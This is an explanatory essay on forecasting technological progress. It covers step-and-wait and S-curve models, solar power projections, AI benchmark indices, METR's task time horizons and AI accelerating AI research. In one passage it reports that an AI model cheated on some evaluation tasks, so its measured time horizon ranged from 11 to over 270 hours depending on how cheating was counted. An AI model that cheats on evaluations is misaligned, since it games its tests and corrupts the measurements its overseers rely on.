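A fuller version of the model adjusts the size of the steps and the length of the waits for other factors, including the number of competing technologies. Steps tended to be smaller and waits longer when there were more competitors.

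Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of each series and compared the model with several rivals. They fitted the rivals to all the technologies together and started each rival's forecasts from the last known value. The table gives the median error in the logarithm of performance.

| Model | Past performance only | With other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Step and wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | |
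| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Exponential (Moore's law) | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The step-and-wait model had the smallest error, and the forecast of no change had the second smallest, even counting models not in the table. Many of these technologies hardly changed over five years, and a model that assumes steady growth is wrong in those cases.

The results for individual technologies confirm this. The fuller version of the model was best or joint best for 10 of the 25, with zero error for five of those ten. Zero error was possible only if the model correctly forecast no change, so a model that always forecasts no change would have done equally well on those five. For light-emitting diodes, which improved greatly, the fuller version was wrong by a factor of about four on average, slightly worse than the exponential model. The evidence therefore better supports using it to avoid forecasting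 progress too soon than to predict when a jump will come.

The five-year test also favours cautious forecasts. Over 20 years, a technology with a steady drift moves far from its starting point, so a forecast of no change becomes very poor. Sood and colleagues did not test horizons that long.

The model's advantage for quantum computers is that it treats a long gap between records as evidence of slow progress. But the published formula averages only completed waits, so an ongoing stall does not affect the forecast until it ends. The history is also very short, with only five waits between the six error-rate records, so the forecast would depend heavily on the typical technology in the sample, meaning light bulbs, monitors and printers.

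## Adoption curves and the unknown ceiling

Adoption means how many people use a technology or how much of it is in operation. It has a ceiling, because a country has a limited number of households to buy a telephone and limited demand for electricity. The usual model of adoption is an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, speeds up and then levels off at that ceiling.

Forecasters also fit S-curves to performance, on the theory that a design yields smaller and smaller improvements until another replaces it. Improvement is a different process from adoption and need not keep pace with it. The essay *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* describes the common mistake of assuming that a product that has saturated its market has also stopped improving. Television sets keep getting better, even though most households that want one already own one.

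Physical laws sometimes set the ceiling for a performance curve. For example, no solar cell can turn more than 100% of the sunlight it receives into electricity. But forecasters usually have to estimate the ceiling of an adoption curve from the data.

### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve:

Y(t) = L/(1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Y(t) is adoption in year t, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. The midpoint t0 is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Well before the midpoint, exp(−k(t − t0)) is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters. Dropping it gives

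Y(t) ≈ L·exp(−k·t0)·exp(k·t)

This is exponential growth. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line with slope k, and its height depends only on the product L·exp(−k·t0). Early data can therefore determine k and this product, but not the ceiling L or the midpoint t0 separately. If the ceiling is ten times as high and the midpoint comes ln(10)/k years later, the product is the same and so is the early curve.

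With k at 0.3, that delay is 7.7 years:

| Year | Ceiling 100, midpoint in year 20 | Ceiling 1,000, midpoint in year 27.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 18 | 22 |
| 20 | 50 | 91 |
| 30 | 95 | 668 |
| 50 | 100 | 999 |

In year 10, the first technology has reached about 5% of its ceiling, and the two curves differ by only 4%. Real records are far too noisy to show this gap. Wagenvoort (2026) estimates in the doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves* that a typical technology's actual adoption at this stage differs from its underlying curve by about 28%.

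### Estimates that are too low, and a few that are far too high

A logistic curve fitted to early data still gives an estimate of the ceiling, and Wagenvoort used simulations to test its accuracy. He generated 10,000 artificial series from a known curve, with random deviations of about 10%, and fitted a curve to the part of each series before adoption reached 5% of the ceiling. The median estimate was 40% of the true value, and half of the estimates were between 20% and 55% of it. A typical forecast followed the true curve until adoption reached about a fifth of the ceiling, then levelled off much too soon. The estimates stayed too low until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve.

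These results come from a fitting method that suited the noise in the data. Wagenvoort also tried the more common method, *non-linear least squares*, which minimises the squared errors in the original units. Its median estimate was better, at 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling.

Wagenvoort suggests that this bias helps explain why forecasters have so often underestimated renewable energy. The bias can explain only some of those errors, because many official projections came from models that search for the cheapest energy system and do not fit S-curves.

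The thesis also proposes a correction. A forecaster simulates many series with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short, and scales up the original estimate accordingly. On the artificial data, this brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling. For the world's solar capacity, using data from 1975 to 2024, the corrected forecast is about 9,000 gigawatts in 2030, roughly five times the 2024 level. But the solar record is about five times as noisy as the main simulations, and the correction worked less well even when Wagenvoort only doubled the noise.

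In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) tested fitted S-curves on real data. They treated each of 148 subject categories in a large online archive as a technology and counted the papers posted in it each month. For each category, they made one three-year forecast from the first third of the record and another from the first two-thirds. They compared the S-curve with a simple ARIMA model and a recurrent neural network, a type of model designed for sequences. The table gives the percentage errors for the categories they kept out of the network's training.

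| Method | First third: median | First third: mean | First two-thirds: median | First two-thirds: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 43% | 5,876% | 23% | 35% |
| ARIMA | 52% | 60% | 27% | 50% |
| Neural network | 32% | 43% | 25% | 39% |

A few very inaccurate forecasts produced the very high mean error for S-curves on the shorter records. When the number of papers had hardly grown, the fitting procedure could place the start of a growth spurt just after the last data point, because nothing in the data ruled it out. Across all 148 categories, the S-curve and ARIMA had similar median errors (36% and 38%), but the S-curve's mean error was 985%, compared with 50% for ARIMA.

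Glavackij and colleagues conclude that forecasters should prefer a simple ARIMA model to an S-curve, and their results support this for young fields. On the longer records, the S-curve had the smallest errors of the three models, but the differences were small and the test covered no more than about 15 categories. The study also used the number of papers posted each month, a measure of research activity, which has no obvious ceiling. It is therefore better evidence against automatically fitting S-curves to short records than against using them to forecast product adoption.

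The neural network did best on the shorter records, probably because it had learned from about 13,000 stretches of data in other categories. Early in a series, the data contain little information about its future, so a forecaster needs other sources.

### Learning from 120 finished curves

Wagenvoort and colleagues took that information from technologies whose growth was complete or nearly complete. According to the thesis, which includes an earlier version of their paper, they collected 1,362 series and kept 120, ranging from medieval monasteries and canals to mobile phones. Each technology had to have reached at least 80% of its estimated ceiling.

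They used the *Bertalanffy-Richards curve*, which biologists developed to describe the growth of animals:

Y(t) = L/[1 + exp(−β·k·(t − t0))]^(1/β)

This is the logistic curve when β equals 1. Wagenvoort and colleagues set β to 2/3 for every technology, which makes yearly additions peak when adoption is at 46% of the ceiling instead of 50%. As β approaches zero, a rescaled version becomes the *Gompertz curve*, whose additions peak at 37%. It has no exponential phase, because its percentage growth rate falls from the start.

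A single curve explained 93% of the variance after every technology was rescaled to the same ceiling, speed and midpoint. This fit is less remarkable because the sample included only series that covered both the early and late stages of an S-curve, and most S-shaped curves look alike once they are stretched to the same height and width. Hindcasts are a harder test because the forecaster does not know the ceiling.

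They made the forecasts with *Bayesian inference*. Before looking at the series, the forecaster chooses a *prior*, a probability distribution for the ceiling, growth rate, midpoint and noise. The method then gives more weight to combinations of these values that would have made the actual data likely. The computer draws 10,000 combinations according to these weights and simulates a future for each. The spread of those futures gives a prediction interval.

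Of the 120 technologies, 68 had at least five data points by the time adoption reached 5% of its eventual ceiling. Forecasts made at that stage had a median error within a factor of two, even decades ahead. This is a good result, since adoption still had to grow twentyfold to reach the ceiling, but nearly half of the forecasts may have missed by more than a factor of two.

The Bertalanffy-Richards curve had a smaller median error than the logistic curve at every stage of later adoption. The Gompertz curve was slightly better at first, but its forecasts for later stages were much too low and its intervals far too narrow.

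The Bertalanffy-Richards intervals were too narrow as well, so Wagenvoort and colleagues widened them until they contained the right share of outcomes. They chose both the amount of widening and the value of β using the same 120 technologies, so the test is not fully independent. The amount of widening hardly changed when they recalculated it with each technology left out in turn.

### The technologies that did not mature

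A collection of mature technologies leaves out those that failed before maturing. In a hypothetical example, 100 technologies grow at similar rates for ten years, after which 60 follow an S-curve to maturity and 40 collapse and disappear from the records. If half of the forecasts for the 60 survivors are within a factor of two, a researcher who studies only the survivors will report a success rate of 50%. Someone who forecast all 100 in year ten, when nobody could tell the groups apart, would have had a success rate of about 30%.

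The prior makes this problem worse. For every technology, it expresses the ceiling as a multiple of the latest level of adoption. The formula in the thesis implies a median ceiling of about 60 times that level, with a 90% range from 13 to 167 times. Before the growth data are taken into account, the prior gives adoption only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of never doubling. If growth has already begun to slow, the data can outweigh the prior. A technology that grows exponentially and then suddenly stops is the hardest case for this method, and probably one of the least likely to appear in the collection.

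Wagenvoort and colleagues also cut off the years after a technology's peak, when a better one was replacing it, so missing the eventual decline doesn't lower a forecast's measured accuracy in the hindcasts. Recent technologies that spread slowly are also missing from the data because they have not had time to mature, and this may exaggerate how much faster adoption has become over the centuries.

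The thesis acknowledges a bias toward successful technologies. Repeating the analysis with looser filtering, which kept 154 series, gave similar results. This suggests that the filtering did not distort the results much, but the data still omit technologies that left no records. The bias matters less for solar power than for a new product, because solar already supplies a noticeable share of the world's electricity.

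Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that S-curves are regularities in past data and should not be read as causal mechanisms or universal laws. Reading them that way can make a politically contested process seem inevitable. The warning is relevant to Wagenvoort and colleagues, who describe the shapes of their S-curves as "remarkably universal". Even if most completed adoption has followed this shape, a technology now growing quickly may not complete the curve.

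Tankwa also warns against treating different measures of adoption as interchangeable. On a logistic curve, yearly additions peak when total adoption is halfway to the ceiling, so when sales of a durable product start to fall, half of its growth may still be to come. The same data can also correctly be described as acceleration or as a slowdown, depending on whether the measure is yearly additions or the growth rate. If installed capacity goes from 100 to 200 units one year and to 350 the next, additions have risen from 100 to 150, but the growth rate has fallen from 100% to 75%.

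### How much solar power by 2050?

Wagenvoort and colleagues' median forecast for solar output in 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% interval of 18 to 290. According to the thesis, solar output in 2024 was 1.9 petawatt-hours and the world's total electricity generation was 31. The thesis version of the forecast had a similar median, about 80, but a wider interval of 13 to 470. Much of that range comes from widening the interval, and undoing this with the published formula leaves roughly 22 to 200.

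The interval is so wide because solar growth still looks almost exactly exponential. The thesis estimates that solar power has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its ceiling, with a median of 2.2%. The median ceiling is therefore about 45 times the current level, not far from the prior's 60, so the solar record has added little information about the ceiling, as the algebra of the logistic curve suggests. Wind power started from the same prior, but its growth has begun to slow, and its median ceiling is only 2.3 times the current level. The forecast for wind in 2050 is therefore narrower, at 4 to 17 petawatt-hours.

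The lower end of the solar interval is more useful than the upper end. It implies at least a ninefold increase from 2024 and is more than twice 7.7 petawatt-hours, which the thesis gives as the median of the scenarios assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A grid planner who trusts the model can treat those scenarios as too low without knowing where solar growth will stop.

The upper end of the interval is much less useful, because the model contains no information about energy demand. The median forecast is already similar to the useful energy the world consumes today. If total consumption kept growing by 2% a year, it would reach about 140 petawatt-hours in 2050, half the interval's upper end. A planner has good reason to cut off the top of the range, but can't tell where from the adoption data alone.

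Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) forecast far less solar power than Wagenvoort and colleagues. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth based on historical national experience*, they expect solar panels to generate 21% of the world's electricity in 2050, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 10% to 47%. If total generation doubled to 62 petawatt-hours, solar panels would generate 13 petawatt-hours, with a range of 6 to 29. That median would be below Wagenvoort and colleagues' entire interval, and the two ranges would overlap only between 18 and 29 petawatt-hours.

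Jakhmola and colleagues think the ceiling cannot be estimated reliably from early data, so they forecast growth rates from individual countries' experience. They simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each, in which growth began at different times in different countries and came in one or two bursts. They then trained a machine-learning model on these simulations to predict world growth from incomplete national records, and applied it to the real records.

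Jakhmola and colleagues tested the method with data up to 2015. It forecast that solar would supply 4.8% of the world's electricity in 2023, and the actual share was 5.3%. An exponential curve fitted to the world total gave 12%, which was too high because the curve has no ceiling, and a logistic curve gave 1.5% because its estimated ceiling was too low. The method's result may be too favourable, since the researchers kept whichever version of their model performed best for each technology. An eight-year test is also weak evidence of how accurate the method's forecasts for 2050 will be.

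The two groups disagree mainly about how long solar growth can stay exponential. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) reports that a renewable source's growth within a country usually stops accelerating once it supplies about 3% of the country's electricity. After that, its share typically rises by about 0.7 percentage points a year, in bursts that often follow policy changes. World growth can keep accelerating as more countries start to build, but eventually few are left to start. However, the countries that slowed down early were buying much more expensive panels than today's, so forecasts based on their experience may be too pessimistic.

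The forecasts for 2030 differ enough to be tested against each other. Jakhmola and colleagues give a median of 12% of the world's electricity and a 95th percentile of 18%. Wagenvoort's bias-corrected projection of about 9,000 gigawatts would supply around 25%, if output per gigawatt stays the same and total generation grows by 3% a year.

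## Artificial intelligence: a few years of changing measurements

A watt of solar capacity means the same today as it did in 1956, but AI has no unit like that. Researchers measure AI progress with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks given to each new model. A benchmark often stops being useful within a few years, because the best models get nearly everything right. The best-known long series of AI progress starts in 2019. Its makers first published it in March 2025 and have revised it three times since.

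### Scores that end at 100%

Most benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers. If the best score was 40% two years ago, 60% last year and 80% this year, a straight line reaches 100% next year and 120% the year after. Taking logarithms doesn't help, because they suit quantities with no upper limit. The *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers, work better. They rise by about 1.1 when the score goes from 50% to 75%, from 75% to 90% or from 90% to 96.4%, although these gains are 25, 15 and 6 percentage points.

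Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so forecasters know the ceiling, which they rarely do with an adoption curve. The harder problem is that a benchmark can't separate models that all score near zero or near 100%, and models now pass quickly through the range in between. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that leading benchmarks often stop separating models within two years of release. They also cite evidence that test questions have leaked into training data, which can raise scores without any gain in ability. Mistakes in the answer key also limit what a benchmark can measure. If 4% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 96%, and the log-odds stop at 3.2 however much later models improve.

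One remedy is to combine many benchmarks into an index, so that harder tests take over as easier ones fill up. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this purpose. For a similar index of mathematics tests, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a·(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer estimates all three from the results. In an invented example with two tests and a equal to 1, three models would score as follows:

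| Ability, θ | Easy test (b = 0) | Hard test (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

The third model is as far ahead of the second as the second is of the first. Its lead is barely visible on the easy test but clear on the hard one. The method works only if some models are scored on both tests, because otherwise nothing connects the two scales.

An index has no natural unit. Epoch AI scales its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but a 20-point gain does not correspond to any particular amount of work or money. Whether progress looks steady or accelerating also depends on the assumption that equal gains in log-odds are equal gains in ability. And a high index does not guarantee that a model is good at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from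 Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the 100% limit by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

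They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to about 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and the average time of the successful attempts became the length of the task. Kwa and colleagues then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β·(ln h − ln t)))

In this formula, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as h, which implies a β of roughly 0.86. A model with a 50-minute horizon would then complete 80% of ten-minute tasks and 20% of tasks that take a person a little over four hours.

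The horizon measures how difficult a task is rather than how long a model can work by itself, and models usually finish faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

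Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against release date. From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. That is a drift of 1.22 a year in the natural logarithm, or 3.4-fold growth each year. Extending the line gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

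That interval covers noise in the tasks, the models and the human completion times, but it assumes the trend stays constant. Kwa and colleagues warned that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and from differences between test tasks and real work.

### Three revisions

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, changed the software that runs them, and estimated new horizons for 14 models. The two versions of GPT-4 that it re-tested, both from 2023, fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones made the recent trend steeper. The new doubling times can be turned into forecasts by starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, and asking when the horizon would reach 167 hours:

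| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | One-month horizon | Doubling time, new tasks | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | August 2028 | 197 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | March 2028 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | June 2027 | 89 days | February 2027 |

Changing the starting year moves the date by more than a year. Changing the set of tasks hardly moves the date when the full record is used, but moves it by four to six months when the shorter records are used. Part of that shift comes from a change in which models are included, because METR re-tested fewer than half of the models it had measured before.

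The second revision, in March 2026, corrected a statistical mistake. METR (2026) found that it had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on early ones. If horizons double every 89 days, a starting horizon 20% lower delays the forecast date by only about a month. But METR noted that results were becoming more sensitive to such statistical choices because the best models could do almost all the tasks.

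By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Measurement became much less reliable in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The highest figure is over four doublings above the lowest, or more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the table. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

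Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the third revision in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours in late 2026 to one month, about two doublings, by around the middle of 2027.

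### Did progress speed up after 2024?

All the recent estimates of the doubling time are well below seven months. That could mean faster progress, but it could also come from a few models that scored well by chance or from a scale that exaggerates recent gains.

Epoch AI ran the most careful test of whether progress has sped up. It took four measures of capability (the ECI, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index from the machine-learning test WeirdML) and fitted eight kinds of curve to each. It compared the curves by hindcasting, judging them mainly by their errors over the next six months.

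On three of the four measures, two separate lines described the data best, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The split is more convincing than a break spotted on a chart because it follows a known change in how companies build models. Epoch AI also filled in the days on which no model set a record and reached the same conclusion.

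The test does not prove that the two lines could have forecast the change, because nobody could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models before such models existed. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. Even so, the exception is consistent with how companies train models. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models on such problems automatically by rewarding correct answers. The speed-up may be much weaker in other fields.

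Some critics think the trend comes from the way the time horizon is calculated. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic curve almost guarantees steady exponential growth, as long as each new model solves one more task. The argument has some merit at the top of the range, where a single long task can change the estimate a great deal. But the formula does not determine how often new models solve another task, so the horizon would have stopped growing if models had stopped improving in 2025.

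Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore probably comes from measuring progress by how long tasks take humans.

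It can't explain everything, because growth stayed fast above 30 minutes. On the January 2026 tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days. Given the uncertainty in the second figure alone, the doubling time could be anywhere from 76 to 182 days, but even 182 days is shorter than the doubling time of the original trend.

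Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. If METR's professionals take twice as long as an ideal worker would, all the horizons double and the slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of treating these times. The horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The check could not test for one bias, that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and the true trend is steeper than the published one.

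The evidence favours a real acceleration on tasks that a computer can check, but its size is much less certain. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, and expressed low confidence in a trend fitted to them alone. On another programming benchmark they found a doubling time of about 70 days, but they suspected that the benchmark's estimates of how long people need for the easy problems were too low, which would exaggerate the growth.

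### Forecasts that have come due

Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show how much to trust the rest. The resolved forecasts come from several different methods.

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The contest shows how hard bounded scores are to extrapolate, although it tested people's judgment rather than a time-series model.

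In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated a general rating of chatbots by release date, then used an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They made one forecast for models with a simple set of tools and another for the best systems anyone would build. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, included a forecast for the same benchmark, and a commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) compared that forecast with the result that August.

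METR's first extrapolation was for 2029, but we can already check its growth rate. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Kwa and colleagues wrote, and applies their doubling time of 207 days. The last forecast is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026 she raised the long-run trend slightly to allow for a possible acceleration.

| Forecast | For | Predicted | Actual | Error |
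|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Steinhardt's contest, MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple tools | Start of 2026 | 54% | 74% | Too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best systems | Start of 2026 | 87% | 81% | Too high |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | August 2025 | 85% | 75% | Too high |
| Kwa and colleagues, 207-day trend | November 2025 | 2.3 hours | 4.8 hours | Too low |
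| Kwa and colleagues, 207-day trend | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours | Too low |
| Cotra | End of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours (November) | Too low |

Six of the eight forecasts were too low, including the one with the largest error. On MATH, the entrants did not expect a score of about 50% until 2025, but a model reached it in 2022. Measured in log-odds, that error is about four times as large as Pimpale and colleagues' error for the best systems. The two forecasts that were too high were both for a benchmark on which the leading models were already doing well. At that level, a gain of a few points takes a lot of work, because a score of 81% leaves nearly 50% more problems unsolved than a score of 87%.

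The comparison for simple tools is approximate because it uses the benchmark maintainers' result for Claude Opus 4.5 with a bare-bones setup, which may not match the one Pimpale and colleagues had in mind. They warned that their forecast might be too cautious because it did not allow for models that use more computing power on each answer, as reasoning models do.

The time-horizon estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to about 21 hours, so it included the forecast of 2.3 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so by then the 207-day trend was clearly too slow. The faster trend that Kwa and colleagues had fitted to models from 2024 onward, which doubled about every four months, would have given about 7 hours, within the interval. A forecaster in March 2025 would have done better by relying on the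 short, noisy record than on the long one, the opposite of what happened in Farmer and Lafond's test on technology costs.

This evidence does not show that forecasters should always adjust the AI trend upward. The underestimates since 2025 share a cause, the arrival of reasoning models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. People are also more likely to publish a check of their forecast when it was badly wrong. Cotra's 80th percentile was 40 hours, so the outcome so far is high but within her range.

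### When AI speeds up its own development

Unlike solar panels, AI models can help develop better versions of themselves. AI companies use them to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this makes research faster, improvement in one year raises the drift in the next, and a forecast based on past drift will be too low. If computing power or useful training data become scarce, the forecast will be too high. Kwa and colleagues mentioned both automated research and slower growth in computing power as reasons their trend might change.

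Much of the 2026 evidence for feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous nineteen months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

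An experiment gives more direct evidence on a much smaller scale. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was a pilot on one task with an easily measured goal. Speeding up some tasks also speeds up the whole project by less. If AI doubles the speed of half the work and leaves the other half unchanged, the project goes only 1.33 times as fast.

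Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings at Anthropic imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The findings surprised them, although they had already built feedback into their model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Several of their methods are simple extrapolations, which give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is weaker than it looks, since the methods share much of the same recent data.

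The estimate of 1.9 also varied with the analysis, from 1.1 to 2.9, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. The 80% figure is a judgment, not a result of the time series. The estimate of 1.9 covers well-specified tasks, where progress was already fastest.

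dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests another reading of the same chart. A single jump when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. DNA sequencing raised the same question in 2008. A jump raises every later forecast by the same amount, whereas a steeper trend raises them by more each year.

#### Limits on computing power and training data

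Growth in AI computing power has slowed. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The drift in its natural logarithm fell by about half, from 1.8 to 0.9 a year.

Over the same period, the time horizon began to double faster. Capability therefore does not follow chip sales closely from year to year, and a forecaster using only computing power would have predicted a slowdown that did not happen. That slowdown may still come, because companies need time to install new chips and can temporarily shift chips from serving customers to training models. If progress still depends on computing power in the long run, trends fitted to the past few years include some growth from the earlier boom.

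Training data may be another kind of limit, because automatic rewards need answers that a computer can check, and many research decisions have no such answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a normal part of its own work, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing the right experiment depends on this kind of judgment, faster coding will speed up research only until people become the bottleneck.

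Companies' internal records also show shorter horizons than the benchmarks do. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours, not a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

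A constant gap of this size would change the date of a forecast but not the drift. At a doubling time of 110 days, real work would be about a year and a half behind the benchmark. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A growing gap matters more to a forecaster, but four months is a very short record. OpenAI's success rate on those two-to-four-hour tasks had been 23% in March, so performance on real work was improving quickly too.

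#### What the series itself can settle

A time-series model cannot identify the cause of an acceleration. The use of AI in research, spending on chips, the number of researchers and the companies' training methods have all changed together, so many combinations of causes fit the same curve. Nordhaus raised a similar objection to learning curves. Experiments such as METR's pilot isolate the effect of AI on research better, because the experimenters decide who gets which model.

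The model can provide a baseline with dates and numbers, and comparing later measurements with it should eventually reveal feedback or a slowdown. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours at the end of 2026 and the next doubling takes 110 days. After that, each doubling might take the same time as the one before, 10% less because of feedback, or 10% more because resources run short.

| Each doubling takes | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
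|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 320 hours | 1,600 hours |
| The same time | 400 hours | 4,000 hours |
| 10% less than the last | 570 hours | 52,000 hours |

After one year, the highest of the three paths is less than twice the lowest. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12, so measurements this imprecise could not distinguish the paths. After two years they could, but only if METR had suitable tasks. A task of 4,000 hours is about two years of work for one person, and one of 52,000 hours is about 26 years. METR could not time people on such tasks before the forecast date and would have to rely on estimates of their length.
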